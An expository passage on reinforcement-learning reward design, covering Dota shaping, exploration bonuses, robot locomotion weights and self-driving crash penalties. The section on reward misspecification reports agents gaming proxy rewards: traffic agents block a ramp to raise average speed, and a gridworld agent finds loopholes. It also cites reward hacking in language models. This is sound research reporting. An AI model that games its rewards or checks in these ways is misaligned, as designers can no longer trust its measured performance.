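where T is the number of minutes played. A barracks destroyed at minute 40 is worth 6 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.78, against 5 for the win. The raw table makes a barracks look more valuable than the game itself, but by the time teams usually destroy one, the order has reversed.

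The balance also depends on the discount factor, because the win comes later than the barracks. If the win follows five minutes after the barracks falls, a horizon of 180 seconds reduces the win's value from 5 to about 0.94, barely more than the barracks. A horizon of 840 seconds reduces it to about 3.5. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training. In a separate test, it continued training an already skilled version with different horizons. Longer horizons raised the win rate, with diminishing gains, up to the longest it tried (6 to 12 minutes).

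The remaining adjustment is called *team spirit*, a number τ between 0 and 1 that sets how far the heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

If one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, the average is 1. With τ = 0.3, the hero who earned the points receives 3.8 and each of the others receives 0.3. With τ = 1, all five receive 1. Full sharing matches the goal, since the team wins or loses together, but it makes the signal noisier by rewarding heroes for things they had no part in. OpenAI started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1. Its tests are consistent with raising τ during training. Agents early in training learned fastest with τ = 0, and 0.5 became the best value a little later. The tests stopped before the skill level at which Berner and colleagues expect τ = 1 to be best.

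### Without the guarantee

Berner and colleagues write that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that its guarantees do not apply. They don't explain why, but the rules above break the cancellation that the theorem depends on. A hero earns points for gaining gold but loses none when it spends or drops the gold. A hero that loses half its health in the first seconds loses about 0.56 points, but if it heals ten minutes later it regains only about 0.34, because health is worth less by then. A team's accumulated points are not subtracted at the end of the game, so a losing team keeps the points for the barracks it destroyed.

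The program could therefore get better at winning with little change in its shaped reward, as an accident during the project showed on a small scale. While debugging, a team member found that the program won about 55 percent of games against the unmodified version when 128 of the network's learned parameters were set to zero. The shaped reward had hardly changed, which Berner and colleagues give as the reason that training had not found this improvement by itself. Over the whole project, shaped reward did rise along with skill, which OpenAI tracked separately by playing the program against a fixed pool of 83 opponents.

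### Training on wins alone

OpenAI also ran a small experiment that removed every reward term except winning and losing. It measured skill with the TrueSkill rating system, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80 percent of games. The agent trained this way reached 155. A scripted bot that beats beginners but not amateurs scores about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. The win/loss agent needed much more experience than the shaped baseline to reach a given level. It played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

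Berner and colleagues call this result surprising, but elsewhere they describe the additional signals as important for successful training. Both can be true if "important" refers to how much training is needed. The run shows that self-play with only a final result can produce a player well above the scripted bot, but not how much further such a player would improve. Even 175 points is an early stage for the full project, and nobody continued the win/loss run at the scale that produced the champion.

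The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the reward table, because the win/loss run used a horizon of one hour and the baseline used 180 seconds. The longer horizon was sensible, since it lets a win 45 minutes away keep almost half its value. But longer horizons make learning noisier, so some of the lost efficiency may come from the horizon. This is partly why designers use shaping, since rewards that arrive within seconds allow a short horizon, at least at first.

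### Why guidance saves experience

The Dota experiment shows a saving but not its cause. Gupta and colleagues derived one mathematical explanation for small problems. They started from UCBVI, an optimistic exploration algorithm. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses those counts to estimate where each action leads. It then adds a bonus to each action's value and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tries, so the algorithm favors rarely tried actions until it has tried them often enough.

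This works, but the learner has no information about where the reward is, so in the worst case it must visit every state. The bonus also has to be large, because any state might lead to the maximum possible return. Gupta and colleagues gave the learner a rough guess Ṽ(s) of the best return obtainable from each state. They scaled the bonus by Ṽ, so that states with a low guess get a smaller bonus. They also capped the learner's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s), where β ≥ 1 allows for error in the guess.

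Suppose a maze has two doors and an episode lasts 20 steps, with at most 1 point per step. The left door leads to rooms worth 10 points in total, and the right door leads to a hundred rooms from which a learner can never earn more than 2. The guess is 8 for the left side and 2 for the right, and β is 1.5, so the caps are 12 and 3. The original algorithm at first assumes every room on the right could be worth up to 20, and has to look through them to rule that out. With the caps, the learner tries the right door only until it is confident where the door leads. Its estimate for that door then falls towards 3, below the 10 it can get on the left, so it stops going there without having to search the hundred rooms thoroughly.

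Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total return the learner gives up, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. Over T episodes, the main part of their bound is proportional to

H × β × Ṽ_max × √(S_remain × A × T),

leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max the largest guess, A the number of actions and S_remain the number of states that the guess could not rule out. For the unguided algorithm, the corresponding term contains H² in place of H × β × Ṽ_max, and all of the states in place of S_remain. Because of the square root, ruling out three-quarters of the states halves this term. A second part of the bound covers the visits that the learner needs before it abandons the bad doors. This part grows only with the logarithm of T, but it is larger when the bad doors are only slightly worse than the good ones.

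The bound applies to tasks with a finite number of states, a fixed episode length and rewards between 0 and 1, in which each state belongs to one time step. Most importantly, βṼ(s) must be at least the true best value of every state. If the guess for the left side of the maze were 1, its cap would be 1.5, and the learner could settle permanently for the 2 points on the right. Setting βṼ(s) too high is safer but saves less. A designer who does not know β can run several candidate values and use a selection algorithm that favours the ones that earn the most. In simulated mazes this worked about as well as knowing β, except when the guess was poor.

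In those simulations, the version with both changes generally learned fastest, and the cap helped more than the scaled bonus. The benefit was greatest in a maze with a long useless corridor to rule out, and smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Values of 1.2 and 1.5 for β gave similar results, but very large values slowed learning. The tests were favourable because Gupta and colleagues made each guess by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, and a designer would not have those values.

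The bound does not apply to OpenAI Five, which did not count visits or cap its estimates, but there is a looser parallel. Rewards for gold and towers indicate roughly which situations lead to wins, so they steer the learner away from much useless exploration. They also shorten the delay between an action and its reward. The analysis hardly addresses this effect because its learner knows the reward function in advance and plans with it.

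### Robots that walk on weighted sums

The long weighted sum is still the normal way to teach a robot to walk. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of training methods for legged robots, lists the weights for three four-legged machines made by the company Unitree. The main term rewards the robot for moving at the speed its operator commands:

1.5 × exp(−(speed error)²/0.5²).

A perfect match earns 1.5, and an error of half a metre per second earns 0.55. A turning term works the same way with a weight of 0.75. Other terms penalise bouncing (−2), abrupt changes of action (−0.01), motor torque (−0.0002) and joint acceleration (−0.00000025). The last two weights are tiny because the quantities they multiply are large. The reward for Unitree's G1 humanoid also includes a weight of −200 on ending an episode early, usually by falling.

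Few publications record how reward weights are chosen. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) is an exception. It describes training a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed commands over rough ground. A person set the broad goals, and the AI model Claude, working in a coding environment, edited the reward, started runs and read the results. The project took more than 70 training runs in fourteen rounds, some of which were used to trace a fault that froze the simulator.

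In the first round, penalties for posture and movement almost cancelled the reward for following commands, and the robot made little progress. Later, the agent copied four terms from published code, including one for a regular diagonal gait, but it set some penalties too high and the robot fell over at once in every episode. That run had weights of −10 on both body height and tilting. The best runs used the same two weights, but with a stronger reward for following commands and a much lighter penalty for hard contact with the ground. Whether a weight works therefore depends on the others, which is one reason tuning takes so many runs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites research by Booth and colleagues in which people found it surprisingly hard to tune even four weights in small, simple tasks.

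The final reward gave 7.0 for matching the commanded speed, 3.5 for turning and 0.5 for gait, with penalties of 10 for height, 10 for tilt and 6 for uneven steps. Height and tilt penalties of 12 ruined training, and gait weights of 0.25 and 1.0 both did worse than 0.5. The robot stayed upright to the end of 97 percent of episodes, with an average speed error of 0.263. Khandelwal and Gupta report no trial on a physical robot.

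The log also shows that when the agent raised the two command-following weights to 8 and 4, the total reward rose from 153 to 174, but the speed error grew from 0.263 to 0.282. Much of the extra reward came from applying larger weights to the same behaviour. Anyone choosing by total reward would have picked the worse robot, so Khandelwal and Gupta compared speed errors instead.

Some designers have responded by cutting terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, say that humanoid rewards often have more than twenty terms, which makes tuning difficult and the results fragile. They used fewer than ten. The robot earns points for following speed commands, lifting its feet to a set height and staying upright, and loses points for extreme postures, crossed or misaligned feet, a leaning torso and jerky control. The penalties start small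 and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer. With this reward and a fast learning algorithm, two kinds of humanoid learned to walk in simulation in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the policies also ran on the real robots. The reward needed little change between the two robots, which reduces the work of specifying one for the next robot. *T-GMP* (2026) instead adds a learned term that scores how closely the robot's movements resemble recorded expert motion. Its designers found that this term made the robot much less sensitive to the other weights.

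A reward with only a few terms can still miss what the designer wants. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, includes hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched videos of 67 trained policies. Nine had earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To check that the learning process was not the cause, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

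## What published self-driving rewards imply about crashes

The weights in a hand-written reward set how much of one outcome makes up for another, such as how many kilometres of progress make up for a crash in a reward for a self-driving car. Suppose a designer gives the car 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 points per crash. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres then earns 0 points, the same as a parked car. A car that crashes once every 101 kilometres earns 101 − 100 = 1 point over that distance, so it scores higher than a parked car, even though its crash rate would be unacceptable on the road.

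Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated such break-even points for real research projects. They collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and tried to reconstruct the whole reward for ten of them. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers.

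### The indifference-point test

The test uses three outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way: arriving safely, staying parked, and crashing halfway to the destination. The designer works out the return G of each, then finds the probability p of arriving at which a gamble between arriving and crashing is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

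Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated car to cross an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points per time step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. They left out discounting. The returns are then:

- arriving: 20 steps × −0.01 + 1 = 0.8
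- crashing halfway: 10 steps × −0.01 − 10 = −10.1
- staying parked: 100 steps × −0.01 = −1

Solving for p gives 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which is about five safe crossings for each crash. Taking a crossing as about 20 metres and a crash as half a crossing, the break-even car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 metres, or about 110 metres, per crash. The assumptions matter little here. With no penalty for waiting, the figure would be about 260 metres, and with discounting at 0.99 per step, it would be about 140.

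The only other reward that ranked a parked car above a crashed one came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, and its break-even point is 1.02 kilometres per crash. (The appendix lists a crash return of −515.71, but the stated formula gives about −2,342, which yields the 1.02 figure.) The break-even point depends on an arbitrary time limit. LeTS-Drive penalizes every moment of waiting, so a limit longer than the assumed two minutes would lower the return for parking and raise the acceptable crash rate.

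The other seven rewards that Knox and colleagues could test have no break-even point, because crashing halfway returns more than staying parked. In the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) used when they introduced the driving simulator CARLA, the car earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 points if a collision wrecks it completely, which cancels out 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash also ends the episode, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route loses the 500 points it could still have earned, which gives the learner a reason to avoid crashing. But a car that crashes halfway on every trip still gets about 501 points per trip, while a parked car gets 0.

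Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still earn as much reward as a parked car. This implies that the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. Knox and colleagues assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would crash about once every 75,000 kilometres. To set the break-even point at the sober teenager's crash rate, the designer in the first example would need a crash penalty of 75,000 instead of 100. The comparison is rough, since the human figures cover only collisions that drivers reported to the police, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of several thousandfold.

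### Eight checks

The indifference point is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues recommend.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 shaped rewards studied in detail came with a guarantee |
| Preference order | A clearly worse trip with a higher return | 7 of 9 |
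| Indifference point | Too high an acceptable crash rate | The remaining 2 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no term | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms for the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the trained car performs well | 8 of the 8 whose designers described their process |
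| Incomplete description | Details missing from the paper | 9 of 10 |

Failing the checks on shaping, preference order, indifference points or loopholes shows a fault in the reward. Failing any of the other four is only a warning. For example, a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car, and this overlap may or may not be a problem.

The shaping terms rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The racing game had a mild loophole, in that the car stayed in the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, instead of taking the best line.

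### Why crash penalties stay small

One practical argument for lenient penalties is that harsh ones can keep an agent from learning to drive. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if it loses 75,000 points each time, it may correctly learn that not driving earns more reward, and never gain the experience it needs to improve. In a comparison in *DriveMind* (2025), systems whose only reward was −1 for a collision settled at close to zero speed. Another system, which was also rewarded for progress but penalized most heavily for collisions, drove comfortably but often too cautiously.

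Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem with learning, so designers should not solve it by changing the definition of good driving. They suggest giving the learner a better starting policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They tested neither suggestion. To set the true value, they suggest measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

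Low crash penalties still appear in recent work. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car gets 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With those terms alone, two arrivals offset five collisions with vehicles. But safe reinforcement learning usually limits danger separately from the reward, so the trained car may be much more careful than this suggests. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) varies the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver. The policy receives the weight as an input, so one network learns to drive with different levels of caution.

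### How designers choose the numbers

Designing rewards by trial and error is common outside driving too. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people with research experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design rewards by trial and error for an hour.

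The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

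More than half of the participants (53 percent) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least one placement of the food and water, usually because they had ranked the four situations from worst to best and assigned numbers to match. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step. If it goes for food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point per step until it gets back. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. The participant had judged each situation separately, without considering how often the agent could collect each number, and the same mistake led the bicycle to ride in circles.

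Even a reward that defines the right task can be *overfitted*, meaning that it works well with the algorithm or settings used to develop it and badly with others. For example, a large reward might work with a low learning rate but destabilise learning when each update is bigger. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and trained them again. The correlation between the rewards' rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. With one of the rewards, agents were fed for an average of between 87,000 and 102,000 steps during training when the discount factor was 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

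Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards written by the participants, correlations between pairs of algorithms ran from −0.08 to 0.25. Booth and colleagues counted participants as overfitting if a reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm, and 15 of 22 met that test. This may overstate the overfitting, because participants were asked to find a good combination of reward and algorithm, and Booth and colleagues discarded their algorithms before scoring. The computational results don't have this weakness, though they come from a single small task.

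### Traffic that flows better without one car

Overfitting concerns a change of algorithm or settings. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the learner becomes more capable. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but the experiments remain useful because the true reward was known.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulators (road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), then scored the agents on the true reward. The faults were of three kinds, shown here with traffic examples. *Misweighting* means including the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as penalising hard acceleration too little. An *ontological* fault means measuring a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time.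 A *scope* fault means measuring in too few places, such as only on highways, which could push congestion onto local streets.

In the main traffic task, the program controls cars that join a highway from a side road, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose there are 20 cars, and letting one merge slows them all to 17 metres per second. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other 19 can drive at 20, and the average speed rises to 19. But the stopped car never finishes its trip, so the average commute becomes far longer. Larger networks learned to block the ramp, while small ones learned to merge.

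Pan and colleagues made the networks up to 10,000 times larger. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden, because the agent switched to a different strategy, as on the ramp. Longer training, finer control and better observations could also lower the true reward. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have seen little cause for concern. Pan and colleagues also built automatic detectors to flag bad policies, but each did little better than chance on at least one task.

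The other four proxies caused no such harm. One rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also got better game scores. The true reward was also sometimes debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as misaligned because the treatment cost more.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language models, whose proxy rewards track quality early in training but not later. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on a proxy found two separate ways to game it. The paper proposes a hard limit on a separate cost, which guarantees a minimum level of true performance in the gridworld. The guarantee relies on an exact equation linking the proxy, the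 cost and the true reward, which designers of real cars don't have.

### Can designers just adjust the weights?

Designers may not need the right reward weights at the start, because they can train the agent, watch it and adjust the weights. This process removes obvious faults, and Knox and colleagues suspect that it explains why they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. OpenAI Five needed only minor changes to its reward weights, and its designers could always check whether it was winning.

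Watching a car drive works less well for rare events. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that crashes once every 75,000 kilometres drives for 1,500 hours between crashes, so a few hours of watching cannot show whether its crash rate is acceptable. The indifference test needs only the formula and some arithmetic. Watching can also miss harm that is hard to see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The paper's benchmark of automated reward revision found diminishing returns from extra rounds, probably because later rounds mainly adjusted coefficients.

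Adjusting the weights also fits them to the algorithm, settings and training time used in the trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final version for longer than the trial versions. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, longer training was one of the changes that lowered the true reward. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the task reward fixed and adjusting a separate version to speed up learning.

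The task reward still has to be right, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to check it without training an agent. A person ranks several outcomes, and a score from −1 to 1 measures how well the returns agree with that ranking. In the paper's driving example, success returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, so a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips averages 4. If the person would rather leave that car parked, the reward orders five of the six pairs of outcomes as the person does and scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In a study with 11 practitioners on the food-and-water task, those who could see the score were 41 percent more successful at picking rewards that trained good agents. The score covers only the outcomes that the person ranks, so if none of them involves rare crashes, it would not reveal that a reward makes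 a crash every 100 kilometres acceptable.

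## Novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge

OpenAI's designers could reward gold and towers because they knew what progress in Dota 2 looked like. A *novelty bonus*, an intrinsic reward for reaching somewhere new, requires much less knowledge of the task, and one formula can serve many tasks. Researchers developed these bonuses largely on the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge, which *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used as a test case.

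### The first key

The player moves an explorer through a maze of rooms, 24 of them on the first level. The game gives no points until the explorer takes a key in the opening room. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump from there to a ledge, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. A bad fall or a touch of the skull costs a life. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes.

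By 2015, programs that combined reinforcement learning with neural networks played many Atari games well, but most published ones averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. These programs found the reward for taking the key but learned little from it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that the usual explanation, that the programs never found the rewards, is only partly right. A program that presses buttons at random takes the key once every few hundred thousand steps, or roughly a hundred times in a training run of 50 million steps, a common length at the time. By 2018, better algorithms without any novelty bonus reliably scored about 2,500, compared with 4,753 for an average human.

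### Counting visits to screens that never repeat

A count-based bonus like UCBVI's, β/√N, where N is the number of visits and β is a weight, works in a small maze but not in a video game, where a screen counts as new if an enemy has moved a few pixels. Almost every screen has a count of zero, so counts don't distinguish new rooms from familiar ones.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated the count instead. They used a *density model*, a program that assigns each possible screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model simply kept a tally, with N̂ sightings of this screen among n̂ in total, the two numbers would be

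ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving for N̂ gives the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more look at a screen raises its probability under the model from ρ = 0.02 to ρ′ = 0.0297, the pseudo-count N̂ is 2. If the probability rises only from 0.4 to 0.4059, the pseudo-count is about 40, because a model that barely changes must have been trained on many such screens. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which gives 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.035 for a pseudo-count of 2, and 0.008 for a pseudo-count of 40. Training on one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a room stays familiar when the skull moves.

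Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew in proportion to the true count but remained a fraction of its size. They also proved, for a broad class of density models, that 1/√N̂ is never smaller than the *information gain*, a measure of how much the model learns from the screen. This bound links counting to the older idea of rewarding a learner for finding things out.

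On Montezuma's Revenge, the program trained with the bonus learned to move consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, usually choosing one action for every four frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 by 100 million frames. Part of the improvement may have come from a change to the learning rule that moved the Q-values partly towards the whole return of each episode. This change helped with or without the bonus. In a separate trial on 60 Atari games, another algorithm failed to do appreciably better than random play on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

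### Rewarding wrong predictions

A learner can also detect novelty by predicting what will happen next. It predicts well where it has plenty of experience and badly elsewhere, so the size of its error can serve as the bonus. Researchers call this curiosity.

Error in predicting raw pixels is a poor measure of novelty. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No learner can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high, and a learner rewarded for that error keeps watching the leaves even though they are irrelevant to its task.

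They therefore made the predictions in a space of learned features. One network turns each screen s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s). A second network, the *inverse model*, looks at φ(s) and φ(s′) for two successive screens and guesses which action the learner took between them. Training these two together encourages φ to keep whatever reveals the effect of an action and gives it no reason to keep the leaves. A third network, the *forward model*, takes φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s′). The bonus is its error:

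bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, η is a weight, and the double bars with the 2 mean the sum of the squared differences.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze built in the game Doom, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, it never learned to find it without the bonus and always did with the bonus. From 350 steps away, two of the three runs with the bonus succeeded, while all three runs of a version that predicted pixels failed. When they replaced 40 percent of the picture with random noise, the pixel version did much worse, but the version with learned features still got a perfect score from the nearer start.

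The bonus can produce good play even without any task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments. The agents beat random play on 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on the features used for prediction, but did worse than random play on some of the others. One reason for the good results is that dying sends the player back to the start, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well, so staying alive earns more bonus. Another is that game designers tend to place points where players will find something new. Warehouses and hospitals aren't designed this way, so these results may overstate how well novelty would substitute for task reward outside games.

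### The noisy television

Prediction error is a flawed novelty bonus because some things remain unpredictable however long an agent studies them. If a feature is 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss, the best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. In the standard thought experiment, an agent rewarded for prediction error would watch a television showing random static indefinitely.

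In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues tested the television problem in a simulated maze of nine rooms that rewarded the program only for reaching the last room. The program never found the goal without a bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, whether the bonus used features from an inverse model or from a network with random weights, though some programs eventually reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

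This differs from the noise test in Doom, where the learner had no influence over the static, so the inverse model could ignore it. Here the static changed when the learner pressed a button, so features that reveal actions have to encode it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the difference as giving the learner a remote control. An older remedy rewards improvement in predictions instead of prediction error, since predictions of static don't improve, but this takes much more computation.

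### Predicting a random network

*Random network distillation* keeps prediction error as the bonus and changes what the learner has to predict. The method begins with a *target network*, f, whose weights are set at random and never change. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, the *predictor* f̂, trains on the screens that the learner visits to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is

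bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor's error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones. In principle it could learn to copy the target on every screen, which would remove the bonus for new places too. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, training the predictor mostly on zeros and adding a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, as a novelty measure should.

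The target depends only on the current screen, so it involves no chance. The coin toss is no longer a problem, since the predictor can learn the output for heads and the output for tails. Burda and colleagues tested the benefit by changing only the prediction problem, so that the network had to predict features of the next screen. That program ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The tests used *sticky actions*, meaning that the emulator sometimes repeats the previous button press at random so that programs cannot succeed by memorising a sequence. At a doorway, the network therefore could not predict whether the next step would cross it, and the doorway acted as a noisy television.

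Endless static is harder for the predictor in random network distillation to learn than a coin flip, because every image is new and the predictor may never learn them all. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method in a maze where the agent could choose to watch static at any moment, and the static produced the highest bonuses.

### Two streams of reward

Burda and colleagues calculated separate returns for the novelty bonus and the game's points, because a lost game should affect the two differently. If the bonus return ended with the game, an agent that failed a risky jump towards a possible secret room would forfeit all future bonuses, which would make it too cautious. They therefore let the bonus return continue into the next game. The points return still ends with each game, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

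Their value network has two outputs, one for each kind of return, and the program trains on the sum:

V = V_E + V_I,

where E stands for extrinsic (the game's points) and I for intrinsic (the bonus). This also permits separate discount factors. A reward 300 steps away keeps about 5 percent of its value with γ = 0.99 and 74 percent with γ = 0.999. Raising γ for the game's points to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, but raising it for the bonus as well made them worse. Because the size of the errors varies between games and over time, they also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its return varied.

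Without any points from the game, the program still found more than half of the rooms. With both streams it often found 22 of the 24, and it occasionally finished the level. The average scores, from runs of up to about 2 billion frames, were these:

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen prediction | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
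| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The method took little work to specify, since the formula contains nothing about keys or skulls. However, it needed 2 billion frames of experience, about a year of continuous play. It was the first to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal data, but it made little or no difference on three of the other games.

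Burda and colleagues also report that the bonus rarely led the program to save enough keys to finish the first level. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens one door. The last room lies behind two doors, so a player has to leave two easier doors shut, giving up the points for opening them, and carry two keys to the end. The bonus for saving keys was too small and too distant to encourage this.

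### Going back before exploring

In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue that earlier methods had trouble returning to places they had discovered, for two reasons. The first is *detachment*: a novelty bonus shrinks as the learner collects it, so the learner can lose track of a promising area before exploring beyond it. The second is *derailment*: learners explore by mixing random actions into their play, and these can ruin the return trip. If a room lies 200 correct actions away and a learner replaces 5 percent of its actions with wrong ones, it gets there without an error about once in 28,000 attempts.

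Their method, Go-Explore, has no bonus. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, together with the actions that led to each, and repeats a cycle:

1. Choose a situation from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Restore the emulator to exactly that situation.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and replace an old entry if the new route to it has a higher score or is shorter.

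Go-Explore keeps its archive small by shrinking each screen to a coarse picture and grouping screens with the same coarse picture into one *cell*. It adjusts the cell size automatically during the run.

This produces a sequence of button presses that works only if the game responds identically every time. In a second phase, the program uses the best sequences as demonstrations to learn a policy while the emulator applies sticky actions. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method, and 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules. Ecoffet and colleagues also used their knowledge of the game to define cells by the room number, the explorer's position, the level and the keys instead of the shrunken picture. With the reward unchanged, the average on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above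 the human record of 1.2 million.

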